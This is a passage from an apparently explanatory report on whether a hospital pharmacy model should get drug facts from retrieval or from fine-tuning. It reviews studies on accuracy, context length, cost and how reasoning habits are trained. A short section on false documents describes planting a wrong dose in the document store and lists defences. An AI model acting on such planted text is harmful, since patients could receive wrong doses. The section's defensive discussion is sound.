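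The test suited retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage and the search only had to find that passage. Ovadia and colleagues also tried existing exam questions in five subjects, including anatomy and prehistory. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons on these questions, but often by only a few points. They also tried five settings for the number of passages retrieved and reported only the best score. No setting was reliably best, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do slightly worse.

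Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, gave training a better chance by using generated questions and answers instead of raw text. They tested 12 models, with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on simple facts such as the city where someone was born. For retrieval they assumed a perfect search, which always supplied the opening summary of the right Wikipedia article. These are some of their results on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that covers many obscure subjects:

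| Model | No help | Trained | Right summary in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 small, 80 million | 2.7% | 7.3% | 47.5% | 61.4% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Retrieval helped most with the least popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The models remembered little about those subjects, and real search engines also found them more easily, probably because fewer other documents mentioned them. A hospital's own rules are a very obscure subject, so this result favours supplying them in the context.

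The trained models in the table were fine-tuned with adapters. When Soudani and colleagues trained all of StableLM 2's weights on the same questions and answers instead, its accuracy with the right summary in context fell from 76.1% to 32.5%. Training facts in carelessly can thus damage a model's ability to use facts supplied in its context.

### Newer comparisons

BMW has run the test closest to the hospital's situation. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) trained models on 13,936 questions and answers about car manuals and tested them on 1,417 others. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o without retrieval. Every model did better with retrieval than with fine-tuning. With both, the Llama model was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o with retrieval,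 but not detectably better than the same Llama model with retrieval alone. GPT-4o wrote the questions and graded the answers, which may have skewed the comparison between models but is less likely to explain the advantage of retrieval over fine-tuning.

Three other results from 2026 favour training. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeats much of the 2023 design with events from 2024 and questions that combine several facts. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% without help, 32.0% after training on the raw articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. But one large model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so the fine-tuned model was trained on material very similar to the test. It may also have learned what the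 right option tends to look like. BMW's models were also trained on the same manuals used to test them, but they had to write their answers instead of choosing an option, and retrieval worked better than training.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Google's general Gemma 3 with its medical version, MedGemma, both at 4 billion parameters. On 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams, the medical model scored 53.3% and the general one 46.4%. Retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either score. However, the retrieved passages came from explanations of a different exam's questions and may often have lacked the relevant fact. Many of the questions also ask for a diagnosis, which takes more than looking up a fact. The result is a good reason for a hospital to start from a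 medical model, which it can do without training anything, but it is weak evidence on whether a model should memorise facts such as doses or look them up.

In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.92 on questions about Japanese-style river and sediment control standards, against about 2.62 for retrieval from a graph of linked facts. The retrieval system used a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

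Heavier training makes memorising more competitive with retrieval. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on large amounts of generated text beat ordinary retrieval in five of six settings, though they did better still with retrieval added. Premise 3 therefore holds for light training, which is what most organisations can manage, but no longer reliably holds for the best training.

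### Drawing conclusions from a fact

A pharmacist often needs to know what follows from a fact rather than the fact itself. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model draws such inferences. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in two ways, through fine-tuning and by placing the training set in its context.

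The model answered Berglund and colleagues' reversed questions almost perfectly with the facts in its context, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning on them. The researchers then tried syllogisms in nonsense words. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", a model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the facts did better than chance, but putting them in the context worked much better. This advantage shrank on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, where related facts gave the fine-tuned model other ways to infer an answer. When the training set contained only one fact about a category, the context helped very little.

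Lampinen and colleagues could also close the gap by putting the training set in the model's context, having the model write out what followed from the facts, and adding these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often matched or beat the model that had the facts in context. This suggests that much of the advantage of context comes from letting the model draw a conclusion when someone asks for it, whereas a developer who trains facts into the weights has to guess beforehand which conclusions people will need.

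Small models may gain less from the context than larger ones such as Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught invented grammars to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 1,024 example strings. A model passed the test if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better than putting examples in the context for new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods did equally well on other grammars. Larger models learned more from examples in the context, but size made no such difference to fine-tuning.

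A grammar is a pattern rather than a fact, so this result fits the advice to train habits and supply facts. But Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, and in that case learning from the context worked better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. The evidence for teaching procedures by fine-tuning is therefore less clear than this advice suggests.

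### Manner without the facts

In a Salesforce experiment, fine-tuned models seem to have picked up form but lost facts. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures and asked models to answer new questions as those people would. For 100 of them, it compared ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. One put 100 of the person's past answers in the context. Another trained a separate adapter for each person on all their earlier answers, about 1,375 on average.

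| Qwen3-8B | Answers that contradict known facts | Match to personality | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given only the name | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 past answers in context | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| One adapter per person | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| One adapter for all 1,000 people | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning captures how people communicate but not what they know. The first two columns support this, since the personal adapters matched each person's manner best but contradicted the facts more often than the unadapted model did. The last column does not, because the personal adapters were best at picking the right fact from a list and had evidently learned something about each person.

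One possible explanation is that a model trained on real interview answers, which are full of specific details, learns to supply details whether or not it has the right ones. Free answers would give it more room to do this than multiple-choice questions. This would be the same habit of guessing that Dang and colleagues' results suggested. Examples in the context were also only slightly more accurate than giving the model only a name, by 0.9 points on contradictions, so the experiment is better evidence against fine-tuning on a person's words than for putting examples in the context.

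### Passages the search misses

Soudani and colleagues' main results assume that the search always finds the right summary. The best real search method they tested ranked the right summary first for only 59% of the PopQA questions, which lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 81.3% to 61.5%. Supplying the top three results instead of one raised it to 66.7%, still twice the model's accuracy when it answered from memory after training.

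Questions that need two facts are harder, because the search has to find both. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested a keyword search that returned three sentences. The search succeeded on 86% of two-step questions when the collection held only relevant material, and on 68% when it also held 200,000 irrelevant sentences. Two-step questions are one of the clearer cases for using both methods. A model with the facts trained into its weights answered 96% of these questions when it received just one retrieved sentence, because the sentence supplied the first step and the weights supplied the second.

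Splitting documents into short sections can also make answers worse. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, asked Llama 2 7B about 117 recent news articles. Supplying the best-matching whole article worked almost as well as supplying the correct one, but supplying the five best-matching 512-token sections worked much less well. As *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, splitting can separate pieces of evidence that belong together, and the top few results may not include everything needed to answer the question. A hospital should therefore keep each drug's entry in one piece, with its warnings and its dose adjustments for kidney disease, even if that makes some sections long.

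### Accuracy in long contexts

A hospital could avoid missed passages by supplying the whole handbook every time, but models tend to become less accurate as the context grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and all of them did worse with 128,000. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did so 42% of the time with 32,000 tokens and 54% with 128,000.

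The decline can start much earlier. *General Decision Models* (2026) studied Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options. Its accuracy on one benchmark was 93.5% with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of context and 74.5% with about 20,000. Jev and two large general models all used evidence least when it was in the middle of the context, so the order of chapters in a handbook could affect the answers.

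Researchers disagree about whether a longer context lowers accuracy by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell with length even when the models could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Neutral filler barely affected four of them, which kept accuracy between 97% and 100% with up to 4,000 tokens. One 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in that range up to 32,000. Performance suffered mainly from statements that gave a different value for the thing the question asked about. A single such statement raised the measured loss 9-fold to 110-fold.

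Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In the 2026 experiments, the model had to find a value stated in the text, while the 2025 experiments included problems it had to solve after finding the information. If this explanation is right, a long context does little harm when a pharmacist asks for a maximum dose, but more when the model has to work out a dose from several rules. A dose table also contains many values that could be mistaken for the right one, since every row gives a number of milligrams for something similar.

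### False and outdated documents

A rival statement can also be wrong. If last year's dosing leaflet is still in the document store, the search may return it alongside or instead of the current one. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, notes that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. The false passages in *Memory vs. Context?* had a similar effect.

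Anyone who can add a page to the store can plant a false dose without access to the model. The obvious defences are to limit who can add or edit documents, keep only one current version of each, and record every change. A hospital loses these protections if it lets its system search the open web or incoming email.

Training offers no real protection against false documents, because a false page in the training text can end up in the weights, where it is harder to notice and remove. The main difference is that a planted document takes effect at the next question, while a false training example has no effect until the next training run, which gives staff more time to catch it.

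### Keeping the facts up to date

The two methods differ more in daily upkeep than in accuracy.

| Task | Facts in the weights | Facts in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Rewrite the training text, retrain and test again | Edit the document |
| Delete a fact | Retrain without it, or delete the adapter that holds it | Delete the document and its search entry |
| Cite a source | The model keeps no reliable record of where it learned the fact | The system can display the passages it supplied |
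| Restrict who sees what | Train a separate adapter for each group of users | Search only the documents that the user may read |
| Switch to a new model | Train again | Keep the same documents |
| Cost per question | The question and the answer | The supplied text as well |
| Delay per question | Little beyond writing the answer | Searching and reading as well |

Citation matters most to the pharmacist, who can check the model's answer against the cited line in the dose table before giving a drug. Displaying a passage does not prove that the model used it, and *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that small models often fail to use a correct passage. The pharmacist can still catch the resulting error by making that check. A model answering from its weights can also cite a source, but it may be the wrong one.

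In an organisation with confidential records, access control is the strongest argument for supplying facts in the context. Suppose the hospital trains one model on both its public handbook and its staff disciplinary files. Anyone who can question the model might get it to reveal something from the files, and telling it to refuse is a weak safeguard. With retrieval, the search can check the user's permissions first and keep restricted files out of the context, so the model cannot reveal them.

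Facts memorised through fine-tuning have to be trained again into each new model. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) makes this point about fine-tuning in general. Small models improve so quickly that a hospital may want to replace its model more often than it revises its handbook.

Answering from facts memorised in the weights costs less and takes less time per question than looking them up. *In-Cell Learning* reports that it uses about a tenth as many tokens as retrieval. BMW's fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model also wrote shorter answers, averaging 20 tokens against 51 with retrieval.

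### When training the handbook in would pay

Suppose the hospital's handbook has 50,000 tokens, or roughly 37,000 words, and the system sends all of it with every question. A reasonable round price is 50 cents per million tokens. Couch's comparison implies about 46 cents for Sonnet 5, and Sturm and colleagues, using mid-2025 prices, estimated 10 to 52 cents for a 3-billion-parameter model on rented hardware, depending on how busy the hardware is. Reading the handbook then costs 2.5 cents per question. If *T* is the cost of training one edition of the handbook into the model, *h* is the handbook's length in millions of tokens and *p* is the price per million, training pays for itself after

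number of questions = *T* / (*h* × *p*)

For *T*, Han, Kim and colleagues estimate that a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 813 generated tokens for each original token to match retrieval. For this handbook, that means about 41 million tokens. Generating them costs about $43 at BMW's estimate of $1.07 per million for a busy 70-billion-parameter model. Reading the source text and training the small model cost extra, bringing the computing to roughly $100. If staff spend a day or two checking the result, the total rises to around $1,000.

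| What the model reads with each question | Cost per question | Break-even at $100 | Break-even at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole handbook | 2.5 cents | 4,000 questions | 40,000 questions |
| The whole handbook, reusing saved work at a tenth of the price | 0.25 cents | 40,000 questions | 400,000 questions |
| 2,000 tokens of retrieved passages | 0.1 cents | 100,000 questions | 1 million questions |

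The second row is possible because the handbook is the same for every question. The computer can save the KV cache it builds while processing the handbook and load it for the next question. The table uses an assumed price reduction of 90% for this.

If staff ask 3,000 questions a week, the $1,000 training run pays for itself in about 13 weeks compared with rereading the whole handbook, two and a half years compared with reusing the saved cache, and more than six years compared with retrieval. The hospital revises the handbook every year, so in the last two cases it would have to train again long before it recovered the money.

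These savings are small next to the cost of mistakes. Sturm and colleagues measure the full cost of getting a correct answer as

cost = (*G* + *V* + *H*(1 − *R*)(1 − *S*)) / (1 − *R*(1 − *S*))

*G* is the cost of running the model once, *V* the cost of checking its answer, *H* the cost of having a person find the answer instead, *S* the share of answers that are correct, and *R* the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. They set *V* at 10 cents and *H* at $1, which they consider conservative. In one test on vehicle defect reports, an unadapted model was wrong so often that each correct answer cost $1.43, more than paying a person to do the work.

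If nobody tries again, *R* is zero and the formula reduces to *G* + *V* + *H*(1 − *S*). Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth one cent per question, ten times the cost of reading the retrieved passages. Sending the whole handbook would be worth its 2.5 cents if it made the answers 2.4 points more accurate than retrieval does. The formula also assumes that the user notices every wrong answer. In a pharmacy, a wrong dose that nobody notices could cost far more than a dollar, so the hospital should choose whichever method makes errors rarest and easiest to catch, and give token prices little weight.

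## How reasoning habits are taught

A hospital that keeps its dose table in the context still has to decide what to train into the model. Premise 4 is that fine-tuning teaches reasoning habits well. Researchers have improved small models' reasoning with very little data, sometimes for a few dollars, but they disagree about whether this training teaches new habits or makes the model use ones it already had.

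### Four habits in a number game

In the game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) uses the game because it depends more on searching well than on knowing mathematics. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning (RL). Both started with similar low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

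To find out why, the researchers looked for four habits in the models' written solutions:

- Verification means checking a result before relying on it. A pharmacist does this by adding up a day's doses and comparing the total with the maximum.
- Backtracking means dropping an approach that has failed and trying another.
- Subgoal setting means splitting a problem into smaller steps.
- Working backwards means starting from the target and asking what would lead to it.

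Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama before RL, and its scores rose as it began to verify and backtrack more. Llama rarely did either at any point. RL can only reward behavior that appears in a model's outputs, so it has little to reinforce in a model that almost never checks its work.

Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that demonstrated the habits, and repeated the RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, wrote the solutions. The primed Llama improved as much as Qwen had. In the version primed with all four habits, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two, which evidently helped less in this game. Priming with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%, so it needed the habits, not just longer solutions.

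The researchers also primed a version of Llama only on solutions with wrong answers, and after RL it did as well as the version primed on correct ones. It can't have been memorising solutions, since its priming examples included no correct ones.

All these priming examples came from Countdown, so they might have taught only a way of playing Countdown. In a further experiment, the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen and rewritten to emphasise the habits. After RL, Llama again matched Qwen's improvement. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because a small model learned habits from mathematical web pages and used them in Countdown.

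### Structure and content

Gandhi and colleagues changed the answers in their examples. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also damaged the reasoning. They took 4,618 traces that a reasoning model had written for mathematical problems, corrupted them in various ways, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a Qwen model on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

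| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces without words such as "wait" and "but" | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |

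Training on reasoning traces with 70% of their digits replaced still produced more than half of the improvement gained from unaltered traces, even though the altered ones were full of false statements like "1 + 1 = 3". Shuffling the steps eliminated the improvement, although each step was still correct. Deleting the steps left the model worse than before training, even though the traces still ended with a full, correct explanation. Apparently the model needed training on the dead ends and corrections as well as the final solution.

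The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the result. When all the digits in the training examples were replaced, the model could hardly solve anything, presumably because it had learned to write random digits. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise, since one of the four tests has only 30 problems and another has only 40. The model had 32 billion parameters, so a hospital can't assume that a model a tenth of the size would tolerate the same errors in its training examples.

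Li, Cao and colleagues also found that, with up to 17,000 examples, training adapters worked about as well as training all the weights. They take this as a sign that the model was learning patterns of reasoning, since earlier studies had found adapters considerably worse than full training at absorbing knowledge.

### Thirteen trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) is the most extreme test of how small such an adapter can be and how little training reasoning needs. Jack Morris, who led the work, also made the case for putting documents into the weights. The paper starts from a difference in how much information supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL give a model.

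The worked solutions in SFT contain the useful steps, but also their writer's choice of words, layout and variable names. Nothing marks which of these made the answer correct, so the weights have to store all of them. In RL, the training signal is only whether each of the model's own attempts was right, so four attempts provide at most four bits of useful information. The attempts also differ in wording, but wording unrelated to success appears in both right and wrong ones, so its effects tend to cancel out over many attempts. RL therefore provides much less information than SFT, but nearly all of it concerns the task, so a tiny update might be able to store it.

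The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues devised a smaller kind called TinyLoRA, which changes each frozen weight matrix *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + *U* Σ (*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ) *V*ᵀ

The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe its few strongest patterns. The main experiments use two of these patterns. Each *P* is a small, fixed matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, which control how the existing patterns mix. Many weight matrices can share the same *v*, which further reduces the number of trained values.

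They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With only 13 trained numbers, RL raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. By the earlier estimate, the pharmacy's 100,000 facts need about 4 million bits, nearly 20,000 times as much. The same account fits Tan and colleagues' finding that SFT stored secrets and RL did not.

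The 15-point gain is probably smaller than it looks. In the same paper's results on harder tests, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and the 13 numbers raise it only to 91.8%. The 88.2% comes from another group's evaluation, and Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it reflects the prompt or how the software reads the answer, much of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short RL runs mostly had this effect. A much longer run in that study also improved the reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under grading that was lenient about format.

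On six tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, training only the 13 numbers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. Format alone seems unlikely to explain all of these gains, although the untrained scores again come from the other group. The 3-billion-parameter version gained much less from a tiny update. Training 16 numbers raised its average from 32.7% to 37.1%, less than a third of the improvement from training all its weights. It needed 252 numbers, still a tiny fraction of its weights, to reach 45.0%, so a smaller model apparently needs a larger update.

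Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and needed to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They add that the results may not extend beyond mathematics. The Qwen models' pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same accuracy.

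### A few changed tokens

If RL changes so little in the weights, it might also change little in the text the model produces. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) compared four RL-trained models with the models they started from, at every token of their solutions to mathematical problems. The trained and original models had different most likely tokens at only 1 to 4% of positions. At nearly all of those positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top five, and on average it ranked about second. The differences occurred mainly where the original model was uncertain about the next token.

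The researchers then had the original model write solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Its accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. Both models always wrote their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement was bound to reproduce the trained model's solution and therefore its accuracy. The more informative result is that few corrections were needed.

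Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a better version of this test. They sampled text from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as usual, but used the RL-trained model's token at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the original model solved 10.0%, the RL-trained one 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" alone produced about a third of the gain. Rules for inserting "Wait" at set points did not reproduce the rest, so the later choices depended on the problem. A few changed tokens can have large effects because the model continues from each one. The mixture's solutions were almost twice as long as the original model's.

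A small adapter can hold the whole correction. Akgül and colleagues trained adapters with under 0.5% of the models' parameters to imitate the RL-trained versions, using 100 problems, and matched their accuracy. They then did without RL altogether, in a method called ReasonMaxxer:

1. The original model attempts each problem 20 times. The researchers keep 50 problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
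2. They mark the tokens at which the model was most uncertain.
3. They train an adapter to make those tokens more likely if the attempt succeeded and less likely if it failed, while penalising changes everywhere else.

This method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 18.2% to 28.2% at a cost of $4. The best conventional RL version scored 28.7% and cost an estimated $200. On one of the tests, about half the gain came from learning from failures. The full method raised the model's score from 29.8% to 50.2%, while training only on its successful attempts, which amounts to SFT on the model's own work, raised it to 39.8%.

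### Taught, or made more likely?

Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL selects among solutions a model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* offers direct evidence for this view. After RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 GSM8K problems it had previously got wrong. The original model, given 64 attempts at each of these problems, solved all 29 at least once.

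An even simpler intervention can have the same effect as RL. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the model continue, without changing its weights. Starting with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised the score of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 42% to 78% on 500 mathematics problems. The RL-trained version scored 75%.

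Olmo's developers publish its training data, so Wang and colleagues could investigate why "Okay" works. The later part of pretraining included reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of those traces began with "Okay". The researchers repeated part of that training with every "okay" changed to "chicken". The accuracy of answers that began with "Chicken" then rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as for answers that began with "Okay".

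Olmo's developers had already taught it to reason this way by putting worked reasoning into its pretraining data. Not every model starts with these habits. The 2024 Llama model that Gandhi and colleagues studied hardly ever checked its work and needed examples before RL could help. A hospital that starts from a recent model is probably closer to the Olmo case and may only need to bring out habits that the developer has already trained into the model.

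RL can also produce procedures that a model almost never used before. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) showed this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a model on an artificial language in which they knew every rule. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a", so two steps reduce "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps, and the hardest problems needed more single steps than the output limit allowed. During RL, the model began to combine rules and go from "bae" to "a" directly. Before RL, it solved no problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, but afterward it solved such problems reliably within 16.

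Training the model only on its own successful solutions produced earlier gains, but the gains then stopped. A solution can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and a model trained to imitate that solution also learns the invalid step. RL compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps common in failures become less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they used RL to train Qwen3-4B, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, to simplify logical circuits.

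The two findings are compatible. RL mostly selects among the model's existing methods when the model can already solve a problem occasionally, as on ordinary mathematics tests. It can also build a new method when a problem requires a new combination of skills the model already has, but it doesn't do so reliably. *OMEGA* found in 2025 that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) attributes much of what looks like a strengthened habit to RL matching each problem with the best method the model already has.

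The hospital can resolve this dispute for its own purposes by testing the model before training it. It can give the model a few dozen realistic cases, with the relevant part of the dose table, and let it attempt each one 50 times or so. If some attempts are right, RL or a cheap substitute like ReasonMaxxer can build on them. If none are, the model first needs worked examples.

### Long solutions and small models

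The best reasoning model available may write worked examples that are too long for a small model to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of different sizes on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematical problems. The solutions in one set were short, while those in the other came from a reasoning model and were long, with much backtracking. They averaged each model's scores over five mathematics tests.

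| Student model | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 31.5% |

Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from the short solutions, while larger models learned more from the long ones. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones worked better than using either kind alone, and raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 45.9%. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which even a small amount of training data with long solutions sharply reduced small models' accuracy.

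The gap was much narrower for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialised for mathematics. The researchers suspect that general small models struggle partly because they lack the knowledge of the field needed to follow an expert's reasoning. If they are right, a hospital can't teach a model reasoning habits entirely separately from knowledge of the field.

However, the comparison left out the models as they were before fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated it with the same data and code, and found that most of the models scored lower after fine-tuning than before. The original experiment therefore mostly measured which solutions did less damage. These Qwen models had already been trained heavily on mathematics, and 7,500 more examples in a different style may have disrupted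 what they had learned.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then turned to tasks that small models did badly, such as sorting words and keeping track of objects that people swap. Fine-tuning usually helped on these. Of the ten tasks where fine-tuning helped consistently, long solutions from a reasoning model put the smallest students at a disadvantage on only two. Much stronger teachers generally produced better or equally good students. The researchers advise measuring the model before fine-tuning, and preferring the stronger teacher if fine-tuning helps. VibeThinker-3B shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn long and difficult reasoning, though only with far more training than a hospital would attempt.

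Another way around the gap is to have the small model supply its own examples. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each Countdown problem 64 times and then judge its own attempts. They kept the correct judgments and combined them with the attempts into traces in which the model tries, notices a mistake, tries again and finally succeeds. They fine-tuned the model on these traces and then trained it with RL, using only problems with three numbers, and tested it on problems with four to six.

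| Preparation before RL | Harder Countdown problems, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| The model's own rearranged attempts | 2.8% | 25.1% |

The rearranged attempts barely helped until RL taught the model when to check and retry, so a test between SFT and RL would have made them look useless. This also helps explain why SFT and RL work well together. SFT can show a model a habit it seldom uses, and RL can then teach it when the habit helps.

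### Habits outside mathematics

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and number puzzles, because a program can check the answers there. Sprague and colleagues also tested their Countdown model on other tasks. It scored higher than a model trained with RL alone at multiplying long numbers (35.0% against 24.4%) and at making words out of initials (12.1% against 8.7%), but slightly lower on common-sense questions. It kept checking its work on unfamiliar tasks, but sometimes checked badly. When it had to unscramble letters into a word, it often couldn't tell whether its answer was an English word. A pharmacy model that checks for drug interactions could fail in the same way if it doesn't recognise one.

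In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters on two kinds of spatial question, which are further from ordinary mathematics but still involve coordinates. One gives an observer's position and heading on a map and asks whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. The other, from the StepGame test, describes where several people stand in relation to one another and asks for the relative position of two of them.

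The original model answered 0% and 19% of these correctly, mostly because it went on reasoning until it ran out of space. A published edit to its weights that stops this looping raised the scores to 22% and 34%. Describing the method in the prompt, even with worked examples, did not improve the scores further, so Couch's advice to write a better prompt would have failed here. The researchers then trained a rank-1 adapter, with 0.09% of the model's parameters, on worked solutions, and the model scored 100% and 98.8%. With a larger adapter, 448 examples were enough for 96% and 91%. Training that larger adapter on the answers alone gave scores of 24% and 12%.

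It is less clear that the model had learned a general habit. An adapter trained without some of StepGame's sentence patterns correctly answered 82% of questions that used them. But one trained only on the easier half of the levels scored 42% on the harder half, and accuracy on unseen combinations of heading and answer was only 33 to 50%. In one error, the model correctly wrote that for an observer facing east "right is south", then concluded that south was behind, which is true for an observer facing north, a case included in the training data.

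Consistent mistakes in the training data did far more harm than the wrong answers in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. When Yang and colleagues moved every conclusion one place round the compass, the adapter learned the altered rule and got all 128 map questions wrong. Gandhi and colleagues' wrong answers followed no such rule, and the RL afterwards rewarded only correct answers. A hospital can probably tolerate scattered mistakes in its worked examples, but if every example omits the dose adjustment for kidney disease, the model will learn to omit it too.

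The adapters also applied their new procedure to questions it didn't fit. Before the spatial training, the edited model was right more than 90% of the time when asked which of two points on a map was nearer to a third point. Afterward, its accuracy fell to between 0 and 2%, because it applied the StepGame procedure to every such question and answered with a direction. An adapter trained only on the map questions had likewise treated StepGame questions as map questions, and training on both kinds together fixed that. The hospital should therefore mix its interaction checks with the other questions that pharmacists ask, including some that look similar but need a different procedure.

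## Training a small model to reason over supplied documents

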